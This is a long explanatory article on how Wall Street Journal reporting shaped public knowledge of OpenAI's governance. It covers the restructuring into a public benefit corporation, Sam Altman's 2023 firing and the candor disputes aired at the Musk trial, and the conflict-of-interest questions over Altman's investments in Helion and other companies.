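# How The Wall Street Journal's Scoops Shaped Public Understanding of AI Lab Governance

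## How is OpenAI governed, and how does the public learn about it?

The Wall Street Journal (the Journal) is a US newspaper owned by News Corp, a media group that has licensed its journalism to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2024. The Journal's reporters have published a series of scoops about OpenAI. Many concern lab governance, meaning the rules and bodies that decide who controls an AI company and who can check its leaders. These stories cover the private investments of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; his candor with the directors who removed him for a few days in 2023; and the company's move from a research charity towards something like an ordinary corporation.

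### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors for straying from the mission, and the people it is meant to benefit cannot easily sue either. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents those beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. These roles later gave both attorneys general considerable influence over OpenAI's structure.

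By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts. OpenAI set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and capped investors' returns at up to 100 times the money they invested, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and most board members were independent and held no equity. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 but had no seat on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive.

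In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's supervisory role. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they pressed the company, OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI announced the finished restructuring on 28 October 2025.

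According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) held 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, at closing. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Issuing more shares would reduce these percentages. Returns are no longer capped, and every owner now holds ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

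Those percentages do not determine control, because the Foundation alone holds Class N stock, which carries the sole power to appoint and remove the Group's directors. A signed memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets the terms. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or give any other class of share a vote on directors. The Foundation's board may give up its Class N stock. However, it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice, which allows time to object but confers no veto, before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California.

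Jennings and Bonta obtained similar promises on safety. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is only an observer at the Group's board meetings.

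The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When OpenAI described the new structure, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter were also to serve on the Group's board. A second director was to step down from the Group's board by late October 2026. So most of the people who supervise the company for the charity also direct the company. To address this, California required them to take annual training on their duties to each board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) fairly described the business as "technically under the control of a nonprofit".

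### The 2023 firing and Musk's lawsuit

The nonprofit's board had already shown that it had real power. On 17 November 2023 it removed Altman because, according to OpenAI (2023), he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not "malfeasance" or anything to do with finances, safety or security. Axios obtained the memo, and Oreskovic (2023) cited it in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. Brockman resigned in protest, executives and investors pushed for Altman's return, and on 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire both men. In December a special committee of the reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary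 that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had acted within their discretion, but in haste and without hearing him out, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so the official record still does not identify the incidents that led the board to say Altman was not candid. Former directors, Altman's allies and reporters have argued over them since.

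Musk, who now runs the rival company xAI and led an unsolicited bid for control of OpenAI in February 2025, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, and Microsoft for aiding them. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) lists his main claims as breach of charitable trust (diverting assets from the charitable purpose they were given for) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that fairly belongs to someone else). Musk had donated $38 million and said that Altman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyers replied that he gave the money without conditions, had himself supported a for-profit arm, and was trying to damage a competitor. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury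 took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's side promised to appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

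### What OpenAI can keep to itself

A company with shares on a US stock exchange must report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and must disclose large dealings with its executives. OpenAI is private and has no such duty. It does not have to publish its board minutes, the terms it gives investors, or any review of a conflict of interest, where a leader could gain personally from a decision made for the organisation. The Foundation, as a charity, files a public tax return every year, which covers pay and certain transactions with insiders but not what directors said to each other.

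The 2025 settlement with the states made OpenAI's governance only slightly more public. Under California's memorandum, OpenAI must publish its Charter, a statement of principles, and a yearly report on progress towards the mission. It must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but the memorandum does not require it to publish them or disclose how it applied them in a given case. The attorney general's office receives most of the other information, in quarterly meetings with senior company staff and twice-yearly meetings with members of the nonprofit's board. Bonta's office stated that it was "expressly and solely relying upon" what OpenAI had told it. If OpenAI left something out, the state would have to learn of it from someone else, most likely employees, opponents in a lawsuit, or reporters.

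A stock-market listing would change much of this. OpenAI has filed for one confidentially, so the SEC's staff can read the draft but the public cannot. The company announced the filing itself, and Gizmodo used its explanation as the title of an article, *'We Expect It to Leak, So We're Just Announcing It'*. The explanation is a rare admission that the prospect of a leak can force a company to disclose something before any reporter publishes it. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

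The other way the public learns about OpenAI's governance is through litigation. Witnesses at the Musk trial answered questions under oath, and Brockman's testimony revealed financial ties to Altman that OpenAI had never had to disclose. But a trial requires someone with the money and motive to sue, and it usually comes years after the events.

### How a scoop spreads

On the first weekend after the firing, nearly everything the public knew came from leaks. Oreskovic's running summary for Fortune credited developments to Bloomberg, The Information, The Verge, Forbes, The New York Times and Axios, and several of those reports relied on anonymous sources. It did not credit the Journal. One editor's roundup is not a full count of who reported what, but it does show that no single newspaper uncovered the affair.

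A smaller case shows the usual course of a scoop. In June 2026 the Journal reported that a group of states was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to ChatGPT's users and had served it with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Other newsrooms published stories within hours. The Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) and a syndicated story in the Miami Herald (2026) both credited the Journal with the earlier report, but neither added much to it. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to name the states or describe what they had asked for, and a dozen attorneys general had not answered the AP's emails by the time it published. Most people who read about the subpoena probably did so in outlets like these rather than in the Journal, which charges for access. A credit near the bottom of the page may be the only sign that the Journal reported the news first.

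A story may then reach officials. Berber Jin and Kate Clark published a Journal article on Altman's outside investments on 16 April 2026. Twenty-two days later, James Comer wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest as chairman of the US House Oversight Committee (2026), which has wide powers to investigate. Five of the letter's nine footnotes cite that article. Comer also borrowed its wording for his first demand, a briefing on the "audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers". He wrote that "news reporting indicates" directors had wanted Altman out because they knew too little about his investments. The board's 2023 statement had not mentioned investments, and Comer had no fuller explanation from OpenAI to quote, so he used the newspaper's account of the board's motives.

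He also cited Reuters for what had come out at the Musk trial, and one of the two Reuters reporters was Deepa Seetharaman, formerly of the Journal. Few reporters break these stories, and they change employers. Seetharaman spent a decade at the Journal, covering first Facebook and then AI. She left in the spring of 2025 (Roush, 2025, *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing*), and the National Press Foundation now lists her as a Reuters correspondent on AI and OpenAI. Jin arrived in June 2022 from The Information, a subscription site about the technology business, to cover start-ups and venture capital (Roush, 2022, *WSJ hires Jin to cover VC and startups*). Clark, who has the same beat, worked at The Information and then Bloomberg before the Journal hired her in December 2025 (Roush, 2025, *WSJ hires Bloomberg's Clark to cover startups and venture capital*). The fourth of the Journal's main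 reporters on OpenAI is Keach Hagey, who also wrote *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman.

### Telling influence from attention

Many stories about OpenAI have drawn attention without changing anything. Four questions help identify the ones that did more: was the reported fact new, did anyone later confirm it, did anyone act on it, and would it have come out anyway?

When rival outlets credit the Journal for a fact, that is good evidence it was new, because newsrooms dislike crediting competitors. But ten outlets that all cite the Journal don't confirm its report, because they are all relying on one source. Sworn testimony, an internal document or an admission by the company counts as independent support. A pleading, the court filing in which a party sets out its allegations or defences, does not, because a lawyer can take an allegation straight from a newspaper.

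Official action can be hard to trace to a particular news outlet. Comer's footnotes tie his letter to a specific article, but Jennings's office said only that she began her review of the restructuring "in reaction to news" of OpenAI's plan, without naming an outlet. Her case shows that press coverage can prompt a regulator to act, but not whose coverage did. In May 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general asked the SEC to give OpenAI's filings especially strict scrutiny, and the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* accuses Altman of "a history of self-dealing". The subject and timing match the Journal's April article, but Brockman had testified in the meantime, and such a match is much weaker evidence of the Journal's influence than a footnote.

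Nobody can know for certain what would have come out without the 2023 leaks, but when and how the same facts appeared elsewhere gives some indication. If a competitor published a fact a day later, the Journal made it public one day sooner. If the fact otherwise surfaced only because a judge ordered documents produced two years later, the Journal gave directors, regulators and staff two years in which they could have used it. Some facts, such as the contents of WilmerHale's full report, have no scheduled public release.

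## What did the Journal add to the account of Sam Altman's firing?

### Early reporting, with the reasons missing

For days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, outsiders could not find out what he had done. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described a growing number of official explanations, none of which settled the question. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, told staff the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took him to mean that the company was developing AI too fast.

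The Journal's coverage that November gave this theory some support. It reported that OpenAI executives had discussed Helen Toner, a director and AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. They had also discussed there how to cut the company's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The Journal had much less on the board's reasons. People familiar with the executives' side told it that the directors had called Altman so deft that they could not give a specific example. In December, Toner told the Journal that the cause was lost trust, not safety, but she would not give details.

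By the end of 2023, the Journal could show that trust had broken down and roughly who had sided with whom, but not whether the directors had any evidence. They did have evidence, in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to three of them before the vote.

The board's vague statement also interested the SEC. In February 2024 the Journal reported that the agency was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. It had subpoenaed the company in December and was examining Altman's internal communications. Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) and a Reuters story in BusinessLIVE (2024) repeated the news, citing only the Journal. According to Republic World's *SEC investigating whether OpenAI investors were misled*, some of the Journal's sources called the inquiry a predictable response to the board's statement, and others said the SEC had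 not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading.

The SEC inquiry does not appear to have led to public charges. The SEC does not usually announce that it has closed a case, so the inquiry may have lapsed. In March 2024 OpenAI said in its summary of the WilmerHale review that the old board had not acted out of concern about what the company told investors. This removes the main reason to suspect that investors were misled, though it does not prove they were told the truth.

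### What Keach Hagey's excerpt claimed

On 28 March 2025 the Journal published "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", an excerpt from Hagey's *The Optimist*. It drew on dozens of interviews with insiders and described the specific incidents that the board had withheld.

Some of this was already public. In May 2024 Toner had told a podcast, *The TED AI Show*, that Altman withheld information, misrepresented events and was "in some cases outright lying to the board". *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her statement that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sworn evidence followed in January 2026, when the court in Musk's lawsuit unsealed partial depositions from most of the people involved. In May the jury heard several of them testify in person or on video. Besides Toner and Sutskever, the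 most important witnesses here are Tasha McCauley, a former technology founder who also voted to remove Altman, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the firing.

| Claim in the excerpt | Public before March 2025? | Support under oath |
|---|---|---|
| Altman said three GPT-4 features had safety approval, when one did | In general terms, from Toner | McCauley |
| Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval | The test was; his silence apparently was not | McCauley |
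| Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund without telling the board | Yes, from Toner | Toner |
| Altman falsely said that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | In outline, from Toner | McCauley |
| Altman falsely said that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | Apparently not | Murati |

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review new models before release. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to a summary of the excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley agreed in her deposition, quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, that Altman's assurance was a factor in the firing. Her answer is good evidence of why the directors fired him but weaker evidence of what the safety board had approved, because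 the lawyer described the incident in his question and she only had to agree.

Microsoft gave users in India access to GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the safety board had reviewed the model. The New York Times reported on the test in June 2024. Hagey added that a director heard about it from an employee just after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, also described the release at the trial. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its own procedures before its models became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

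The $175 million **Startup Fund** invested in young AI companies, and the directors had assumed that OpenAI owned it. In the summer of 2023 one of them learned by chance that OpenAI's investors were not getting its returns, and it took months to establish that Altman was the owner, as Al-Sibai retells it in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. The excerpt did not name the director, but Toner's deposition identified him as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, who heard questions about the fund at a dinner with founders and investors and then emailed the board. Altman said that the arrangement was temporary and that he did not profit from it. Toner objected that he had kept quiet about it while serving as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She had made the same point in her 2024 interview, so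 the excerpt mostly added detail to a known story.

**The remark about Toner.** In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. According to Hagey, Altman then falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. Toner had already accused Altman of lying to directors to push her out, and the excerpt added the names of Sutskever and McCauley. McCauley, the best witness to what she said, supported Hagey's claim in her deposition and at the trial. Even if Altman invented McCauley's support, there was a real complaint against Toner. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported her removal.

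Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had decided GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, did not need to go before the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had sent the model for review anyway, to be safe, but she had learned that she could not rely on Altman's word on a safety question. In the same deposition, lawyers asked whether Altman was candid with her by the autumn of 2023, and she replied "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

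### Where the board's evidence came from

The New York Times had reported in March 2024 that Murati took concerns about Altman to the board. Hagey showed how much the board's case depended on Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever called Toner, said little, and suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati told Toner that after she had criticised Altman, he brought a human resources representative to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Murati and Sutskever then sent the sympathetic directors long PDF files by self-deleting email.

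Sutskever's deposition confirms most of this. He wrote the 52-page memo because the independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a vanishing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". On the witness stand in May 2026, he confirmed that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

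The deposition also tested the Journal's accuracy directly, a check that anonymously sourced stories about a boardroom rarely face. The lawyers had made Hagey's article an exhibit, and Sutskever said he had not spoken to her. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read him the sentence saying that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's make-up would allow Altman's removal, and he said it was correct. She then read him another, which said that he had expected employees to cheer the firing. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

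Eddy questioned Sutskever further about the quality of his evidence. The memo included a claim about why Altman had left his previous job running Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to the human resources executive who sat in on Murati's meetings. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". McCauley also called the GPT-4 Turbo incident a factor, but she relied on screenshots, so her testimony and Sutskever's add little to Murati's own. Toner and McCauley had, however, seen for themselves what Altman told the board and what he left out.

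Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati wrote Altman a list of complaints in September 2022, more than a year before the firing. She objected to constant changes of priority and to hearing his concerns from other people. The list shows that she did not invent her complaints about his management for the board.

Murati's role helps explain why the directors said so little. They had just made her interim chief executive, and they could not describe their evidence without revealing that much of it came from her. In one meeting, a group of executives that included Murati gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the executives would quit. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, accepted the explanation only in part, arguing that protecting Murati was no reason to keep the board's case from her. Trial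 exhibits show that the directors did eventually explain it to her. In the early hours of 20 November, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". She was still the first to sign the staff letter threatening to quit. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever attributed the board's performance to the directors' inexperience, which he said had led to a rushed process.

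### Was it a revolt over AI safety?

In Hagey's account, the complaints that moved the board to fire Altman in 2023 were about his honesty and how he treated colleagues, and they came largely from two executives who were helping to build OpenAI's models. This makes it hard to believe the popular version of the firing, in which directors frightened by AI, or loyal to effective altruism, had tried to stop OpenAI. Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related". Toner had said in 2024 that no technical advance had alarmed the directors. In its summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI agreed with the directors on this point, ruling out product safety and the pace of development as the board's reasons.

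Hagey gave more weight to the dispute over board seats. "There was a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board," she said in an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. Toner's deposition supports this account. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because his company, Quora, sold access to language models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. The directors had already agreed that only involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify someone, and Quora was not training any. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more closely.

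Safety was still part of the dispute. Three of the five incidents in the excerpt involve the joint safety board. McCauley testified that the failure to add an AI safety expert to OpenAI's own board had "exacerbated our concerns", and Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Sutskever also recalled that the other directors were open to merging with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, but those talks were very brief and are weak evidence of why the directors had voted as they did. McCauley's testimony suggests how concerns about safety and trust were connected. The directors' job was to oversee the for-profit company, and they no longer trusted what it told them. A director who was told of three safety approvals when there had been only one would have had reason to object, regardless of their views on the dangers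 of AI.

Mowshowitz called the excerpt the best-researched account of the firing but objected to its opening scene, in which the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman over dinner that effective altruists have taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" will destroy it. Mowshowitz did not doubt that the conversation took place, but he noted that the rest of the article refutes Thiel's theory and worried that people who stopped reading early would believe it. He had argued since 2023 that the firing was about Altman's conduct, so he had a stake in how people read the article. Still, his concern is reasonable, because readers of a long story behind a paywall may see only its opening. The summaries that reached a wider public mostly avoided this problem. Al-Sibai, Windows Central and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* all wrote about distrust and deception, and none mentioned effective altruism.

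### How Altman, Murati and OpenAI replied

None of the three seems to have answered the excerpt point by point. When The Verge had earlier asked Altman why the board lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them." Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* that at the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and his removal an "incredible betrayal". He said there had been misunderstandings, he was not aware of some of the accusations, and "I was not trying to deceive the board". He thus denied intending to deceive the directors, which leaves open whether they received false or incomplete information.

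OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions about Toner's 2024 interview. Its fullest reply came through Eddy's questioning of Sutskever, which challenged the board's hurried process and second-hand evidence more than the incidents themselves.

Murati stood by her criticism of Altman but also criticised the directors. She testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that she wanted Altman back because OpenAI was in danger of falling apart. She said he still told people what they wanted to hear after he returned, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives Altman's defenders a reason to discount her account. Sutskever also has a rival company, but he had a financial reason not to hurt OpenAI. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares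 when the board fired Altman, and he still had a stake when he gave his deposition. The jury decided Musk's case on timing, so it did not have to decide whom to believe.

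## What happened after the Journal reported on OpenAI's restructuring and Altman's investments?

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025 Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and investors including Baron Capital and Valor Equity Partners. Toberoff also gave the letter to the Journal, which put the story on its front page. OpenAI (2025) later said in counterclaims against Musk that Toberoff did this before the letter reached the board. Altman refused the same day on X, which Musk had bought when it was called Twitter. He wrote "No thank you" and mockingly offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's price. Clark and Metz (2025), in *Altman says 'no thank you' to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*, credited the news of the bid to the Journal. They could add little because OpenAI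 declined to comment and Toberoff did not reply.

The Journal reported the offer first because one side in a lawsuit chose it. Toberoff evidently wanted publicity, so the offer would probably have become public within days whichever newspaper he picked.

The price of Musk's bid mattered more than who reported it. OpenAI was planning to take its business out of the nonprofit's control and give the nonprofit a stake in the new company in return, but the size of that stake was undecided. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had argued that the nonprofit's assets should total "well north of $30 billion". It repeated that figure in a letter to Bonta and Jennings, which relied on Reuters and the Journal for its account of the plan. Musk's group was now offering about three times as much. Nolan (2025) explained in *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* that the directors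 could refuse the bid because their duty was to the mission, not to the highest bidder. But after refusing $97 billion, they would struggle to justify giving the nonprofit less, and California could block a deal if it thought the price was too low.

When the restructuring closed that October, the Foundation kept control and received a stake worth about $130 billion. The stake was worth more than Musk had offered, but that is poor evidence that his bid raised the price, because OpenAI's valuation had risen from $157 billion in October 2024 to about $500 billion. Musk's bid equaled 62% of the older valuation, while the Foundation ended up with 26% of the company.

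In April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI for unfair competition, calling the offer a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising and restructuring. Its lawyers noted that the letter contained no evidence of financing. They said one backer, Ron Baron, had admitted on CNBC to committing only $5 million and had suggested the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. They also traced the price to a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

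OpenAI alleged that it was harmed partly by publicity, saying the bid and the "media firestorm" around it forced the board to commission legal and financial analyses of an offer that OpenAI regarded as fake. The directors unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. OpenAI did not accuse the Journal of getting anything wrong, and its lawyers cited the article for Toberoff's promise to match or beat any higher offer. Both sides agree on what the letter offered but disagree about why Musk sent it. The May 2026 verdict resolved Musk's own claims but did not settle the dispute over his motive.

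### The Journal in Musk's complaint

Musk's lawyers had not seen Microsoft's contract with OpenAI when they wrote his *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025, para. 194), so they also relied on the Journal, taking the terms of Microsoft's investment from its reporting. According to the newspaper, Microsoft was entitled to 75% of OpenAI's profits after the first $194 million, until it had received $17.3 billion. Its share would then fall to 49% until it had received 100 times its investment. The lawyers combined these terms with OpenAI's fundraising total and calculated that the company would need $2.2 trillion in profits before the charity received more than a nominal 2%. In a footnote, they noted that the Journal gave its source as "company documents" and concluded that the figures probably flattered OpenAI and Microsoft.

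In paragraphs 134 to 142 of Musk's complaint, his lawyers accuse Altman of self-dealing without citing any newspaper as a source. Most of the paragraphs begin "on information and belief", which means that a party believes something but does not know it first-hand. One alleges that Altman owned 7.6% of Reddit and that his stake gained $69 million when OpenAI agreed to license Reddit's content. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had used both figures in an August 2024 letter to Altman and credited them to the Journal. Musk's lawyers may have taken them from the Journal's article, the letter or another outlet that repeated them.

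Later in the complaint, the lawyers cited the August 2024 letter as a sign that officials were worried about Altman's self-dealing. All three mentions of the $69 million probably go back to the Journal's investigation, though a reader could easily count the newspaper, the letter from Congress and the lawsuit as separate sources.

The citations to the Journal in Musk's pleadings show only that his lawyers found its reporting useful. The case was decided on timing, so no court ruled on Microsoft's profit share or Altman's investments. But the lawsuit let Musk's lawyers demand documents and question Altman under oath, which reporters cannot do.

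### What the Journal found about Altman's investments

"The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich", by Berber Jin, Tom Dotan and Keach Hagey, appeared on 3 June 2024. It valued Altman's holdings at $2.8 billion or more and reported that a growing number of his start-ups did business with OpenAI. It also reported that OpenAI had set up an audit committee and adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy after his return in 2023.

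Warren and Trahan, both Democrats, based one of their five sets of questions on that article. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2024), they asked for a copy of the policy and a list of the audit committee's investigations into Altman. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell a holding or recuse himself from a decision because of a conflict of interest. When the Journal returned to the subject in April 2026, more than twenty-two months after its first article, OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its safeguards, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026).

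The new article, "Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own", by Jin and Kate Clark, came out on 16 April. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him $66,000 in 2024. Chief executives of public companies usually own a lot of their company's stock and get richer when it does well. Much of Altman's wealth is instead in other companies, some of which sell to OpenAI or want to. He had also pledged start-up shares as security for a line of credit from JPMorgan, and used it to invest in more companies.

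The most important new fact was that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. He had been a Helion shareholder since 2014 and had put in $375 million in 2021. Helion was behind schedule and short of cash when he made the proposal. The proposed deal valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman's stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to evidence at the Musk trial, so a sixfold rise would have taken it to around $10 billion on paper. He also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was completing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI.

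OpenAI's staff doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some avoided an internal channel set up to discuss the deal because they feared their messages would end up as evidence in court. OpenAI decided not to invest, and Helion began seeking a smaller sum at a valuation of $15 billion, less than half what Altman had proposed. But OpenAI signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion then mentioned this contract to prospective investors, so OpenAI could still help raise the value of Altman's stake without investing.

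The article also reported that Altman had approached Stoke Space, a rocket company, in the summer of 2025 and suggested that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office, an investment nobody had reported before. After the Journal asked about the talks, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. They may have ended because of the Journal's questions, or they may have already lapsed.

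### What recusal covered

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, publicly defended Altman after the April article, calling him "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. One could also argue that OpenAI's safeguards had worked, because Altman had recused himself from the formal decision on Helion and OpenAI had turned the investment down.

Altman testified on 12 May that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported from the court's audio feed. He was answering Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers. This narrow definition allows a chief executive to suggest a deal, argue for it and ask an investor to join in, so long as somebody else makes the final decision. Employees assessing the proposal will still know that their boss wants it and stands to gain. Altman also conceded that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing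 power, and had done so while chairing Helion's board.

He did answer other questions, saying that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion and that a 2024 agreement only gave it the chance to do so later. He knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but not its details. He said the $200 million Reddit deal had come out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best.

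The trial confirmed much of the Journal's reporting on the scale of the problem. Financial disclosures showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. But in GeekWire's account of the day, neither Altman nor Helion's spokesperson addressed the $500 million figure or the $35 billion valuation. The spokesperson said only that Altman had recused himself from "a potential deal". Those two numbers, which made the April article striking, still rest mainly on the Journal's reporting.

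Altman had left Helion's board in March, before the article appeared, so the story did not cause his departure. Helion said he left so that it and OpenAI could explore working together.

### Who acted on the story

Comer's letter of 8 May is the clearest official use of any Journal story about OpenAI. It centred on the Helion proposal. He wanted to know whether executives were using charitable money to inflate the value of companies they partly owned, and he quoted the Journal on the $500 million, the valuation and the employees who stayed out of the internal channel. Besides the briefing, the House Oversight Committee asked for every conflicts policy OpenAI had had since 2015 and all documents about the audit committee, by 22 May. The request was not a subpoena, so OpenAI was not legally obliged to answer.

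Four days later, ten state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman. The other nine were from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's announcement. They argued that once OpenAI's shares were trading, they would enter the pooled funds in which states invest, making state pension funds "forced buyers" whether or not they trusted the company's chief executive. They asked the SEC to make sure that OpenAI's filings disclosed its executives' conflicts and transactions, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).

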